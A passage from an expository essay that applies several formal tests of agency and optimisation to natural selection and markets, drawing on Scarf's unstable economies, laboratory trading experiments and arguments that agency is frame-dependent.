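Selection does much better on the adaptation test. Suppose a species of hare is white all year round and lives in permanent snow. If the climate warms and the snow disappears, white fur makes the hares conspicuous to foxes instead of hiding them. An individual hare can't change its colour, any more than a thermostat can change its rule when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But if 1% of hares are brown, brown hares leave 10% more offspring than white ones, and each hare inherits its colour from one parent, then brown hares will make up 99% of the population after about 96 generations.

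The trait has changed because its effects changed, which is what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. This verdict is an inference from their definition. If it is right, selection adapts the hares as the designers adapt the thermostat, but without requiring anyone to understand foxes.

Natural selection also passes the further checks. Suppose a zoo breeds exactly two offspring from every hare, whatever its colour, and uses stored eggs and sperm to replace any that a fox kills. Colour then no longer affects reproduction, and selection stops responding to changes in the snow or the foxes. So by Kenton's procedure, selection values reproduction for its own sake and survival only as a means. Erosion failed a similar check because it continued after the total energy loss stopped depending on the streams.

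Selection here "values" reproducing more than one's rivals, not more reproduction overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding 10 offspring to everyone's payoff would raise mean fitness, but defectors would still out-reproduce cooperators by the same margin.

The population can respond only if suitable variants exist or arise by mutation. If all the hares were white, an investigator might wait thousands of generations and see no change. That would be weak evidence that selection can't adapt, just as a person's failure to adapt to a change they haven't heard about is no evidence that people can't adapt.

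The other is the ambiguity that affected the thermostat with the extra relay. If the policy is the mixture of colours in the population, it has changed from white to brown. If the policy is "what reproduces more becomes more common", it has stayed the same, and the colours are just the state it acts on. The case for the first reading is stronger here than it was for the relay. A hare's colour is fixed for life and affects what happens to it throughout, so it is natural to treat a lifetime as a trial and a generation as a round of learning. The first reading also fits how Kenton and colleagues treat a program and its training.

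### An objective that nobody wrote down

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser as an internal search, which excluded the bottle cap, requires an explicitly represented objective. They nevertheless count evolution as an optimiser. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a post from the AI safety community, argues that by their own definition they shouldn't.

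The post makes three arguments. First, there is no separate system called "evolution", only populations whose gene frequencies change. Second, nothing in nature contains a statement of what fitness is. Third, what evolution moves towards depends on the organisms that are already there, so it can go round in circles, as the lizards do. The post compares this to a theme-park ride called the Lazy River, where underwater fans push the water round a level loop. A floating ball might seem to be rolling downhill at each point, but a ball that rolled downhill all the way round would finish lower than it started.

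A commenter replied to the second argument with one line of code. To find 1 ÷ √x, a computer can start with a guess y and repeatedly replace it with

y × (1.5 − x × y² ÷ 2)

For x = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, this gives 0.472, then 0.498, and soon 0.5. The gap between x and 1/y² shrinks, but the computer never calculates it. Similarly, Flint's program for the square root of two uses a slope and never evaluates the quantity it is reducing. It would be odd to deny that either program optimises just because its code omits an unnecessary calculation.

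The commenter cited AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, as a counterexample to the third argument. Its opponent changed whenever it did, so its training could in principle have cycled too. The post's author admitted that this training is plainly optimisation, became much less confident in the argument, and decided that the requirement for an explicit objective needs revising.

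The requirement does help exclude objectives invented after the fact, such as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The commenter therefore suggested a weaker version: an observer must be able to work out the objective from the parts of the process without first running the process to see where it ends up.

This seems a better condition, and the first two populations meet it. An observer can calculate from the fitnesses of the genotypes that mean fitness will rise in the first and that defectors will spread in the second, although the spread of defectors is a strange objective. The third population doesn't meet the condition when it moves in a closed loop. Any objective that depends only on the population's make-up has the same value whenever the population returns to its starting point, so it can't have increased throughout the loop. The third argument is therefore sound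 for populations like this one, but it doesn't extend to evolution as a whole.

Another comment argues that evolution is a local optimiser, which follows the slope of fitness for one population in a slowly changing environment. It cites horseshoe crabs and coelacanths (a kind of fish), which have both changed little over a very long time. This is often right, but a slowly changing environment isn't enough. In the prisoner's dilemma population, mean fitness falls by two-thirds even though nothing outside the population changes.

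### Selection and prediction

*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* proposes two ways that any entity can be good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide the entity's behaviour, or some process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome before. A hacker who breaks into a secure system works by prediction. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic by selection, since those without resistance die. Many cases are mixed, such as dog breeding, where people predict which parents will have good puppies and then select among the puppies.

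According to the post, people make characteristic errors when they mistake selection for prediction. They expect the behaviour to keep working in new circumstances, when often it doesn't. Human appetites evolved where sugar and fat were scarce, and now lead people to eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts. People also see intentions where there are none, or assume a tradition is useless because they can't find anyone who thought it through, although generations of trial and error may have shaped it.

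Commenters questioned how sharp the distinction is. Prediction may itself involve selection, if a mind considers several hypotheses and keeps the one that fits best. The post describes gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, as a selective process, but one commenter objected that it has no population of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it can be seen as selecting among all possible small steps.

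Even if the boundary is vague, the practical difference between planning and selection is where failures happen. A breeder can reject a plan in her head and lose only time, but under natural selection the white hare has to be born and caught by a fox. Selection also can't act on effects a variant hasn't had yet, which is why defectors spread through a population that would be better off without them.

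Prediction and selection can also produce each other. Someone who sets up an art contest predicts that judges will select good art, and the artists predict what the judges will like. Selection, in turn, has produced animals that predict, probably because conditions in many places varied too much for fixed responses to work. Those animals can use their foresight for their own ends, as people do when they use contraceptives.

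## Markets and price systems

A market consists of people with their own goals, so almost anyone would call its parts agents. Their agency doesn't show whether the market as a whole pursues anything, just as a cheetah's agency doesn't show whether natural selection does.

The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, describes prices as a way of passing on information that no single person has. In his example, the price of tin rises because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. People who use tin then use less of it without needing to know the cause, and the effect spreads to substitutes for tin, to substitutes for those, and to everything made from them. Hayek compares each producer to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

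Hayek says the price system produces a result that a single mind might conceivably have reached if it had all the information. No such mind exists, and nobody designed the price system. People stumbled upon it and then learned to use it. Hayek warns that its adjustments are probably never perfect, but he was impressed that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to.

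### One price

The simplest theory of price changes is that a price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer, and falls when they want less. Economists call the difference excess demand. In an invented market for a single good with price p,

demand = 100 − 2p
supply = 20 + 2p

At a price of 20, buyers want 60 units and sellers offer 60. Suppose the price changes each day by an eighth of excess demand, and a rumour pushes it up to 26. Buyers then want 48 units and sellers offer 72, so the price falls by 3 to 23. The next day it falls to 21.5, and it keeps halving its distance from 20. This is negative feedback, and like other feedback it can overshoot. If the price changed by half of excess demand instead of an eighth, it would drop from 26 to 14, return to 26, and swing between the two forever.

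With the slower adjustment, the market passes Flint's test because the price returns to 20 after any disturbance to it. In this respect the market resembles a thermostat, although nobody chose the target price. However, a thermostat keeps its room at the same temperature when the weather changes, whereas the market price settles at 25 if buyers become richer and demand rises to 120 − 2p. The market instead keeps the gap between demand and supply at zero.

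A government can use a tax to change the price this market settles at, much as a person uses a dial to reset a thermostat. If sellers have to pay a tax of 4 on each unit, the price to buyers settles at 22 and sales fall from 60 units to 56. The market returns to the new price as reliably as it did to the old one, so it scores well on retargetability.

The theory doesn't explain who changes the price. Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century economist who developed it, described a procedure called *tâtonnement*, or groping, which economists now picture as the work of an auctioneer. The auctioneer calls out prices, asks people what they would buy and sell, and adjusts the prices until every market balances. Nobody trades before then. The procedure is a useful simplification, but Plott (2001), in *Equilibrium, Equilibration, Information and Multiple Markets*, reports that it works very badly with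 real people. They don't have to stand by the quantities they name, and in many experiments with several goods, no trades took place.

Plott's own account shows that a market with one good can have several basins of attraction. Sellers sometimes offer less as the price rises, much as a person whose hourly pay goes up may choose to work fewer hours. Demand can then equal supply at several prices, only some of which are stable. When the experimenters shifted demand so that the current price became unstable, trading moved rapidly to a higher price. They then imposed a price ceiling just below the unstable price, and trading fell to a lower, stable price.

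Removing the ceiling should have changed nothing, because the market was already at a stable price below it. Instead, prices jumped past the unstable price and moved toward the higher stable price. Plott concludes that the theory of adjustment is partly wrong. For Flint's test, this means a market can leave its basin when the only disturbance is the removal of a ceiling that prices were already below.

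### Many prices at once

The price of one good also affects demand for others. Goods are gross substitutes if a rise in the price of one always increases demand for the rest, as dearer butter increases demand for margarine. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved that if all goods are gross substitutes, prices that follow excess demand reach equilibrium from any starting point. (An equilibrium is a set of prices at which demand equals supply for every good.)

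The following year Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, published the first examples of economies in which this fails. Their consumers are ordinary, and each does as well as they can at the current prices. The simplest economy has three people and three goods, which Goeree and Lindsay, in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, call apples, bananas and coconuts. One person starts with an apple and wants apples and bananas in equal amounts, so an apple without a banana is useless to her. The second starts with a banana and wants bananas and coconuts, and the third starts with a coconut and wants coconuts and apples.

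Fix the price of a coconut at 1 and call the prices of apples and bananas a and b. Then

excess demand for apples = 1 ÷ (1 + a) − b ÷ (a + b)
excess demand for bananas = a ÷ (a + b) − 1 ÷ (1 + b)

The first term in each line is what the buyer wants and the second is what the seller offers. Demand equals supply for all three goods only when every price is 1.

Now suppose that apples cost 2 and bananas still cost 1. Supply and demand for apples still balance, although we would expect a surplus at twice the equilibrium price. The coconut owner cuts his order from half an apple to a third. The apple owner also cuts what she offers from half to a third, because she is richer than before and wants to eat more of everything, including apples. Her extra spending leaves bananas in short supply, so their price rises.

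A little algebra turns the two formulas into a simple rule. The price of apples rises whenever *bananas* cost less than 1 and falls whenever they cost more. The price of bananas rises whenever *apples* cost more than 1 and falls whenever they cost less. Neither depends on whether the good's own price is too high or too low. Starting from a = 2 and b = 1, prices therefore go round in a loop:

| Apples | Bananas | What happens next |
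|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Bananas become dearer, which starts to bring apples down |
| 1 | 2 | Apples fall past their equilibrium price |
| 0.28 | 1 | Bananas fall past theirs |
| 1 | 0.28 | Apples rise past theirs, and the loop starts again |

Scarf proves that the loop never closes in on the equilibrium. If all three prices are free to move, the sum of their squares and their product both stay constant. When the prices are scaled so that their squares add up to 3, their product is 1 at equilibrium and less than 1 everywhere else, so prices that start with a smaller product can't reach equilibrium. A push only moves them to a different loop, so the market fails Flint's test, as the rock-paper-scissors population did.

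The goods are not gross substitutes, because a rise in the price of bananas reduces demand for apples. The market would pass the test if people had different tastes. Suppose each person spent half their income on each of the two goods they like, whatever the prices. Excess demand for apples would then be 1/(2a) − 1/2, so the price of apples would go to 1 regardless of the price of bananas, and the price of bananas would follow it to 1.

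Scarf found the same instability with smoother, less extreme tastes and with people who start with a little of everything. He thought such instability was probably fairly common, but suggested that real markets might avoid it if prices don't follow excess demand or if people's tastes are more alike than those of his three consumers.

#### Circles in the laboratory

An experiment can check whether prices follow excess demand. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004) recreated Scarf's economy with real traders. They paid the traders according to the goods they held at the end of each trading period, using a formula that gave them the tastes in Scarf's model. The traders used a double auction, in which anyone can post an offer to buy or sell and anyone else can accept it at once. Trade therefore takes place at prices far from equilibrium,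 which Walras's auctioneer would forbid, so the theory was not guaranteed to apply.

The experimenters varied only what people started with. As Plott explains, the theory predicts that prices will go straight to equilibrium if everyone starts with the good they don't want. Prices should circle clockwise if everyone starts with one of the two goods they do want, and anticlockwise if everyone starts with the other. Anderson and colleagues found that average prices followed the prediction in each case, though the tendency was weak within a single trading period.

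Goeree and Lindsay repeated the circling treatment with groups of 15 traders, five of each type, in six sessions of up to 15 four-minute periods. Prices moved around the equilibrium in the predicted direction in 79 of the 85 period-to-period changes. They were not close to equilibrium in any of the last seven periods of any session.

These sessions are too short to show what would happen eventually. Plott thought in 2001 that the prices might be spiralling slowly inwards, while Goeree and Lindsay found no sign of convergence. In *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments* (2018), Gillen, Hirota and colleagues chose tastes and starting goods for which the theory predicts an outward spiral, and prices spiralled outwards until they hit a boundary. Trading then stopped, even though people could still have gained by trading more.

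Goeree and Lindsay also tried to fix the market with a new design. Each trader submits a schedule of how much they would buy at each of a range of prices, and a computer finds the prices at which all the schedules balance. Prices settled close to equilibrium almost immediately. The table compares the average results of the two designs.

| | Double auction | Schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 95% |
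| Part of the total that went to apple owners | 51.1% | 32.3% |
| Part that went to banana owners | 20.5% | 35.5% |
| Part that went to coconut owners | 28.4% | 31.2% |

The double auction's 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everything to one type of trader would still produce 67% of the maximum total. The double auction achieved 31% of the possible improvement over that baseline, and the schedules achieved 85%.

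### What a market might be maximising

Even a market that reliably reaches equilibrium is an agent only if it could be said to aim at that equilibrium. Efficiency is a well-known candidate in economics for such an aim. According to the first welfare theorem, an equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other distribution of the goods would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

The proof for an economy without production is short. If there were a better way of sharing out the goods, whoever gained from it would have to receive goods that cost more than her income at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise she would have bought them. Everyone else would have to receive goods that cost at least as much as their incomes, so the goods would cost more in total than everyone's income combined. But people's income in this economy is the value of the goods they own, so both totals are the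 value of the same goods and must be equal.

The argument assumes that everybody takes prices as given, that people always want a little more of something, and that nobody's purchases affect anybody else directly. It also assumes that the market has reached equilibrium, so it doesn't apply to Scarf's economy, where prices keep cycling.

Efficiency is a weak goal because many outcomes are efficient, including one in which a single person owns everything and likes all of it. In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a particular weight for each person, which is a more definite goal.

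Suppose that Ann and Ben share an economy with 10 apples and 10 bananas, and that each has a utility of ln(apples) + ln(bananas). Ann owns three-quarters of everything. Neither can gain by trading, so Ann keeps 7.5 of each fruit and Ben keeps 2.5. This outcome maximises

0.75 × Ann's utility + 0.25 × Ben's utility

If Ben had been the rich one, the weights would have been reversed. So the market maximises something, but we can't work out what it is until we know who owns what.

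A goal built from these weights is strange because it can change when the amount of fruit changes. If a storm destroys half of Ann's fruit, she owns 3.75 of each kind out of 6.25, and her weight falls from 0.75 to 0.6. An ordinary agent who loses half her property has less to pursue her goals with, but her goals needn't change. An observer who wanted to predict the market after the storm would have to recalculate its equilibrium to find the new goal, and would then no longer need the goal to make the prediction.

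#### Why the total need not resemble a person

In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that a market need not behave like one large consumer whose preferences we could discover from its purchases. Each consumer's demand has to satisfy strict consistency conditions, but almost none of these has to hold for the total demand of enough different consumers. The total must still change smoothly with prices, depend only on relative prices, and balance in value, so that what people want to buy costs the same as what they want to sell. As long as no price is close to zero, any pattern that meets these three conditions is the total demand of some group of perfectly consistent consumers.

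For example, if apples cost 3, bananas 1 and coconuts 2, Scarf's three people together want 0.15 more apples and 0.083 more bananas than they have, and 0.267 fewer coconuts. A single consumer who chose this trade would have to prefer it to no trade, since she could have chosen not to trade. If all three prices are equal instead, the same trade is easily affordable, because it gives up 0.267 of a coconut for only 0.233 of other fruit. But the three people's purchases and sales then cancel out exactly, so as a group they choose no change. No single consumer with consistent preferences would make both choices.

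Economists often assume a "representative agent" anyway, one imaginary consumer whose choices stand for everybody's. Alan Kirman criticised this practice in his 1992 essay "Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?" He argued that a group of people who each maximise something need not act as a maximiser together. Even if one imaginary consumer fits their past choices, that consumer may respond differently from the group when a policy changes. The representative may also prefer one of two policies when everyone it represents prefers the other. This last case is the most awkward for a test of agency, because the goal that best fits the market's behaviour would be one that all its members oppose.

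John Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?* that a market can resist exploitation without having a single utility function. He is replying to the many arguments that a rational agent must have a utility function because inconsistent preferences would make it easy to exploit. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, somebody could charge it a small fee for each swap until its money ran out.

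Suppose Ann and Ben jointly own a boat and will swap it only if both agree. Ann prefers boats to caravans, and Ben prefers caravans. They would refuse to swap the boat for a caravan, but if they had started with the caravan, they would have refused to swap it for the boat. A utility function could account for both refusals by ranking the two equally, but it would then have to rank a caravan with new tyres above the boat, and Ann would still refuse that swap. No series of swaps can leave either of them worse off than at the start, because each would veto any swap that made them worse off.

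This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that avoiding exploitation is enough to give a system a goal, but the reply applies less well to a market out of equilibrium. An outsider who knew that Scarf's prices were cycling could buy apples when they cost 0.28, store them, and sell them when they cost 2. If enough people did this, the cycles might well die down, but then the traders' foresight would be stabilising the market.

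### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much of a market's success comes from its traders by replacing the people in a double auction with "zero-intelligence" programs, which submitted random bids and offers and neither learned nor planned. They then added a budget constraint, which stopped programs from buying an item for more than it was worth to them or selling it for less than it cost them. This constraint alone raised efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieve, to nearly 100%, about as high as in experiments with people.

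In a small invented market, one buyer values a ticket at 10 and another at 4, while one seller can supply a ticket at a cost of 2 and another at a cost of 8. The best result is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, for a gain of 8. Without the restriction, the other two may also trade at a random price, which wastes 4 and halves the total gain. The restriction prevents this second trade because no price is both below 4 and above 8.

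The restriction alone doesn't guarantee the best result. The buyer at 10 might buy from the seller at 8, and the buyer at 4 from the seller at 2, for a total gain of only 4. The auction makes this less likely because the highest bid trades first, and a program that can bid anything up to 10 will usually outbid one that has to stop at 4. Likewise, the seller at 2 can make lower offers than the seller at 8.

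Gode and Sunder conclude that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' intelligence or motivation. They generalize this in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), arguing that a market's visible rules cause high efficiency as long as individuals follow them. On this account, an auction works somewhat like a bottle cap, by ruling out some bad outcomes.

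A later paper, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, repeats the simulations and finds that the results also depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading procedure.

It is also doubtful that the budget constraint is part of the auction. A real budget limits how much a buyer can spend, but it doesn't stop someone with 100 from paying 30 for a ticket that is worth 10 to her. She refuses because she knows what the ticket is worth and doesn't want to lose money. A rule against losing trades therefore gives the programs a little of the judgment that the experiment was meant to remove, and their efficiency should be credited partly to them.

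Scarf's economy is another reason not to overestimate the auction. Goeree and Lindsay's traders were people who could learn from one period to the next, and they used the same general kind of auction, yet they achieved only 77% of the maximum. The rules work well for one good at a time, but they don't ensure that three connected markets will work well together.

### Whose ranking?

Measuring optimisation power requires a ranking of outcomes, and every participant in a market has a different one. Suppose 10 people want 3 concert tickets, and the default is a lottery that makes all 120 ways of choosing who goes equally likely. An auction gives the tickets to the three who will pay the most. If we rank the outcomes by the total that the audience is willing to pay, the auction has picked the best of the 120 and scores 6.9 bits. But if the people who can pay less love the band more, the same outcome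 is the worst of the 120 when ranked by the audience's love of the band, and the auction scores zero.

The laboratory results show the same conflict with real payments. Repairing the market with schedules raised total earnings from 77% of the maximum in the double auction to 95%, but it left apple owners worse off. They received about half of the earnings in the double auction, or 39% of the maximum total, and about a third with schedules, or 31%.

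We could avoid choosing between people by using a ranking they all share, in which one outcome is better than another only if nobody loses by it. This leaves most pairs of outcomes unranked. None of the 120 audiences ranks above another, because replacing one person with another always disappoints somebody, so the formula gives the same result for an auction as for a lottery.

#### Predicting the price

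The single market with an equilibrium price of 20 is, like the thermostat, a borderline case for the agent-versus-device test. "The price rises when there is excess demand" and "the price tries to reach the level at which excess demand is zero" predict the same movements.

In Scarf's economy, the rule and the goal of reaching equilibrium give different predictions. Except at the turning points of the loop, one of the two prices is always moving towards its equilibrium value while the other moves away. If an observer records the direction of both prices at ten moments, the rule predicts all 20 directions correctly and the goal predicts 10. These figures are the same as for the two populations under natural selection, so P(agent) is again about 0.0005%. The goal does no better than chance, so it gets zero on MacDermott and colleagues' score.

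The rule that prices move in the direction of excess demand is less reliable with real traders. It held in 131 of 170 cases (77%) in Goeree and Lindsay's double auctions, much more often than expected by chance. Adding a pull towards equilibrium did not significantly improve its predictions.

### Where the adaptation happens

The result of the adaptation test depends on which part of the market we examine. One candidate for the policy is the way prices respond to excess demand. Suppose supply in the invented market bent backwards, so that every rise of 1 in the price increased excess demand by 4 instead of reducing it by 4. At a price of 21 there would be a shortage of 4 units. The usual response, raising the price, would make the shortage worse. A system trying to keep the price at 20 would learn to lower the price instead.

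Plott's traders faced a change of this kind when the experimenters shifted demand, and the price moved away from the old equilibrium until it reached another. So, like the thermostat's rule, the response to excess demand stayed the same when its effects changed. The market balanced again only because there happened to be a stable price further up.

A second candidate is the market's distribution of goods, which adapts easily. If someone discovers that tin makes excellent batteries, tin will go to battery makers within months. If the discovery turns out to be false, the tin will go back to its earlier uses. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adaptation, and Hayek thought that rapid adaptation to changing circumstances was the main problem an economy has to solve.

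We can find out where the adaptation comes from by changing the traders and keeping the auction the same. Suppose half of all apples turn out to be rotten. Human buyers will soon bid less for them. Zero-intelligence programs will keep bidding at random up to the old limit, because nobody has lowered it. The auction rules are the same in both cases, so the adaptation must come from the people.

No one person decides to move tin from cans to batteries, although each step is somebody's decision. A can manufacturer who switches from tin to aluminium because tin has become expensive is responding to the price of tin, and may never have heard of the batteries.

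A further check from Kenton and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that the market values everybody's total welfare for its own sake. Suppose that whenever a trade makes two people better off, some mechanism harms strangers by the same amount, so the total never changes. An agent that cared about the total would have no reason to go on trading, but the traders would continue because each still gains. The river failed a similar check. If we instead remove the traders' own gains, perhaps with a 100% tax, trade stops even where it would greatly benefit others.

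### Markets and group agents

Some philosophers think that a group can be an agent distinct from its members. In the best-known account, *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act on both to change its surroundings when the two don't match. A company can meet these conditions. Its board adopts judgements and plans in the company's name, notices when they conflict, and has staff who carry out the plans.

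On this account, a market is not a group agent, because its members don't form a common view or plan, even indirectly. Each acts on their own beliefs and for their own ends, and the overall pattern is a by-product. If a board votes for higher spending, lower taxes and no borrowing, somebody can point out the conflict and the board can reconsider. When the total demand of Scarf's three people is inconsistent, nobody has made a mistake, so nobody has anything to reconsider.

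A defender of market agency can reply that prices meet many of the requirements List and Pettit set for beliefs. Suppose one contract pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $1 if it doesn't. If they sell for 60 cents and 50 cents, the prices imply probabilities that add to more than 1. Anyone can then sell one of each for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the weather. As people do this, the prices fall until they are consistent, even if no trader cares about consistency.

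Such prices can also represent facts that no trader knows. Plott describes an experiment in which one of ten possible states is the true one. Each trader receives three clues, each with a 1 in 4 chance of indicating the true state and a 1 in 12 chance of indicating any particular other. Even a trader whose clues all agree has only a 75% chance of being right, but all the traders' clues together identify the state almost with certainty. According to Plott, experiments show that double auctions in contracts on each state can combine this scattered information in their prices, although markets are sometimes wrong.

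The reply is fairly convincing about beliefs, and it doesn't depend on a board or office to speak for the market. It is much weaker about desires. The prices of the weather contracts may imply a 55% chance of rain, but there is no outcome that the market would then act to bring about. The nearest thing to a desire is Negishi's weighted sum, whose weights shift whenever a storm, a theft or an inheritance changes who owns what.

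## Why the verdicts differ

A market has prices that behave like beliefs but nothing that behaves much like a desire, so it passes some tests of agency and fails others. The other four cases also get mixed results. The table below lists the verdicts, with the mouse as a control. A dagger marks a published verdict, although the number beside it may come from an invented example. The other entries come from applying the definitions to the invented examples. Where a cell gives two results, each is correct for a different setup of the test.

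| | Optimisation power (bits) | Optimising system? | P(agent) | Goal-directedness score (nats) | Passes the adaptation test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and cheese | 1 per trial | Yes | 85% | 0.69† | Yes† |
| Thermostat | 5 or 0 | Yes, with its room | 50% or 74% | 0.69 or about 0 | No†, but yes with its designers† |
| Bottle cap | 100† or 1 | No†, unless the target is a still pool | 50% or 99.9% | 0 to 2.08 | No, but yes with its makers |
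| Water on a slope | 10 or 0 | Yes, weakly† | 0.009% or 33% | 0.19 or 0.69 | No |
| Natural selection | 6.7 or 0 | In some populations | 0.0005% or 33% | 0.69 | Yes |
| Market | 6.9 or 0 | With one good, yes; with Scarf's three, no | 50% or 0.0005% | 0.69 or 0 | Prices no, distribution of goods yes |

Only six of the thirty cells have a dagger, so the tests' designers might dispute much of the table. The mouse's row is the only one without a conflict, and only under favourable conditions. If a mouse has learned to turn right every time on the ice, its record gives a P(agent) of only 50%. If it has no chance to find out that the ice has changed, it fails the adaptation test.

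### Six choices

Each row of the next table changes one choice and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Choice | First verdict | What changes | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default distribution | The thermostat has 5 bits of optimisation power | The room would otherwise have had a heater fixed at half power, on a day when it is 5 degrees outside | 0 bits |
| Whole or part | A market's response to excess demand fails the adaptation test | The investigator looks at where the goods go, with the traders included | Pass |
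| Actual or counterfactual behaviour | A clockwork mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 nats, the maximum | The investigator moves the cheese and waits for the mouse to adapt | Fail |
| Rival descriptions | The goal of getting nearer to the sea predicts water better than chance does, by 0.19 nats | The goal has to compete with a downhill rule | P(agent) is 2% |
| Source of the goal | Selection scores 0 bits for raising mean fitness when defectors take over | The investigator ranks outcomes by how common defectors are | 6.7 bits |
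| Creation process | The thermostat fails the adaptation test | The designers count as part of the system | Pass |

The 2% for water comes from a new calculation on the invented slope. Suppose ten drops take one step each, two from each of the five cells above the sea. The goal correctly predicts eight of the steps, and the downhill rule predicts all ten. Averaged over error rates, the probability of this record is 1/495 under the goal and 1/11 under the rule, so P(agent) is 1/46, or about 2%. We get the 6.7 bits by recording the share of cooperators to the nearest percent and treating all 101 possible values as equally likely by default.

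The designers of the tests made two of these choices. The goal-directedness score always compares goals with chance, and the adaptation test always depends on what would happen if actions had different effects, so the two tests can disagree about the same system. The investigator usually chooses the default, the boundary, the goal and whether to include the creation process, so a single test can give opposite verdicts on the same bottle cap.

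### Conflicts that vanish

Some of the verdicts in the table only appear to conflict. A cap can keep water in a bottle without bringing back any that escapes, so it can have high optimisation power and still fail Flint's test. A heated room can recover from an open window without being able to adapt to a cooler. If two people agreed on how the room would behave in every circumstance, they could disagree only about what "agent" means.

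Other conflicts shrink when all the tests have to use the same goal. Suppose the only goal allowed for water is to reach the sea. A drop that starts on the summit of the invented slope gets stuck in the hollow, the third of six cells. Against a baseline in which all six cells are equally likely, it scores 0.58 bits, less than the average of 1.0 bits for a cell picked at random. It fails Flint's test because it doesn't reach the target from the summit, and it also fails the adaptation test. P(agent) is 0.009%. Only the goal-directedness score counts in the water's favour, and that score is small. Scarf's prices also do badly on Flint's test and on all three tests of behaviour when the goal is to reach equilibrium.

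Tests of agency still disagree about the thermostat and the bottle cap after we fix the goal, because the verdicts also depend on where we draw the system's boundary and which actions we count as possible.

#### Conflicts that remain

The goal-directedness score and the agent-versus-device test are both meant to measure whether it is useful to describe a system by its goals, so their conflict is real. They disagree about water because the score only requires a goal to predict behavior better than chance. The agent-versus-device test has the better standard here. For example, Dennett's electrician could predict lightning better than chance by supposing that it wanted the best way to ground, but physics gives better predictions.

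The tests also really conflict over the clockwork mouse. The goal of getting the cheese fits the mouse's record perfectly, but anyone who relied on that description would wrongly expect it to turn left after the cheese had moved. The adaptation test is right about this mouse, and its perfect score for wanting cheese is misleading.

It is less clear whether the adaptation test conflicts with Dennett's intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as an alternative to the stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how the stance is interpreted. The two mostly agree if successful prediction has to extend to changed circumstances, but if it only has to cover the circumstances a system normally meets, they disagree about any thermostat that is never connected to a cooler.

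### Relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that any verdict on agency requires choices like these. They start from a widely used definition by Barandiaran and others (2009), in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue them. In their view, each condition depends on a commitment that someone has to make first. Together these commitments form a reference frame, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary.

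They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. We would normally say that the wall's fall began with the ball. But in a causal model, only the variables included in the model can be sources, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether one finds an agent depends on which variables are included.

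The argument about adaptation resembles the problem of the thermostat with an extra relay. Suppose a system follows a fixed rule that gives each input its own output. It adapts whenever its input changes if any change in output counts as adapting, but it never adapts if the rule itself has to change.

Their argument about goals is the least convincing. They point out that a goal under which nothing matters is consistent with any behaviour, and that we could say a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. MacDermott and colleagues' score gives both goals zero, because neither leaves room to beat chance. But the score doesn't exclude every unwanted goal. A heater stuck on still scores 0.69 nats for the goal of making the room as hot as possible, so the investigator does need another principle for choosing goals.

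#### The comparison with velocity

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Observers in both places agree on these figures, and either can work out the other's. They also agree that she is moving 1 metre per second faster than a seated passenger.

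Some choices in tests of agency can change the scores without reversing their order. Suppose two people measure optimisation power with the same ranking of outcomes but different defaults. They may assign different numbers of bits, and one may find a tie where the other finds a difference. But under any default, the chance of doing at least as well as the better of two outcomes can't be larger than the chance of doing at least as well as the worse one, so the two people can't put the outcomes in opposite orders. If they know both sets of probabilities, they can also convert one score into the other.

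Changing the prior weights in the agent-versus-device test also has a fairly limited effect. If two observers have the same lists of rules and goals but give each item weights that differ by up to a factor of 1,000, M_d and M_g can each differ by up to that factor, so the odds can differ by at most a factor of a million. The test classifies the triangle that runs in circles as a device at odds of about 270 million to one, and these would still be at least 270 to one after the largest possible change. For the thermostat with a P(agent) of 74%, the odds are only about 2.9 to one, and changing the weights by a factor of two is enough to reverse them.

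There is no such protection when the goals themselves change, because the two observers are then measuring different things. If the second observer ranks outcomes differently, the best outcome can become the worst. A goal missing from one observer's list has a weight of zero, and no finite factor relates that to the weight another observer gives it. This is how adding one short-sighted goal could raise P(agent) for water from 0.009% to 33%.

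So the analogy with velocity works for only some parts of a frame. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* doesn't separate these from the rest, and it leaves a mathematical definition of frames to later work. Such a definition would need rules for converting results between frames. Without those rules, calling agency "relative" tells us little more than that people disagree.

#### Restricting the frames

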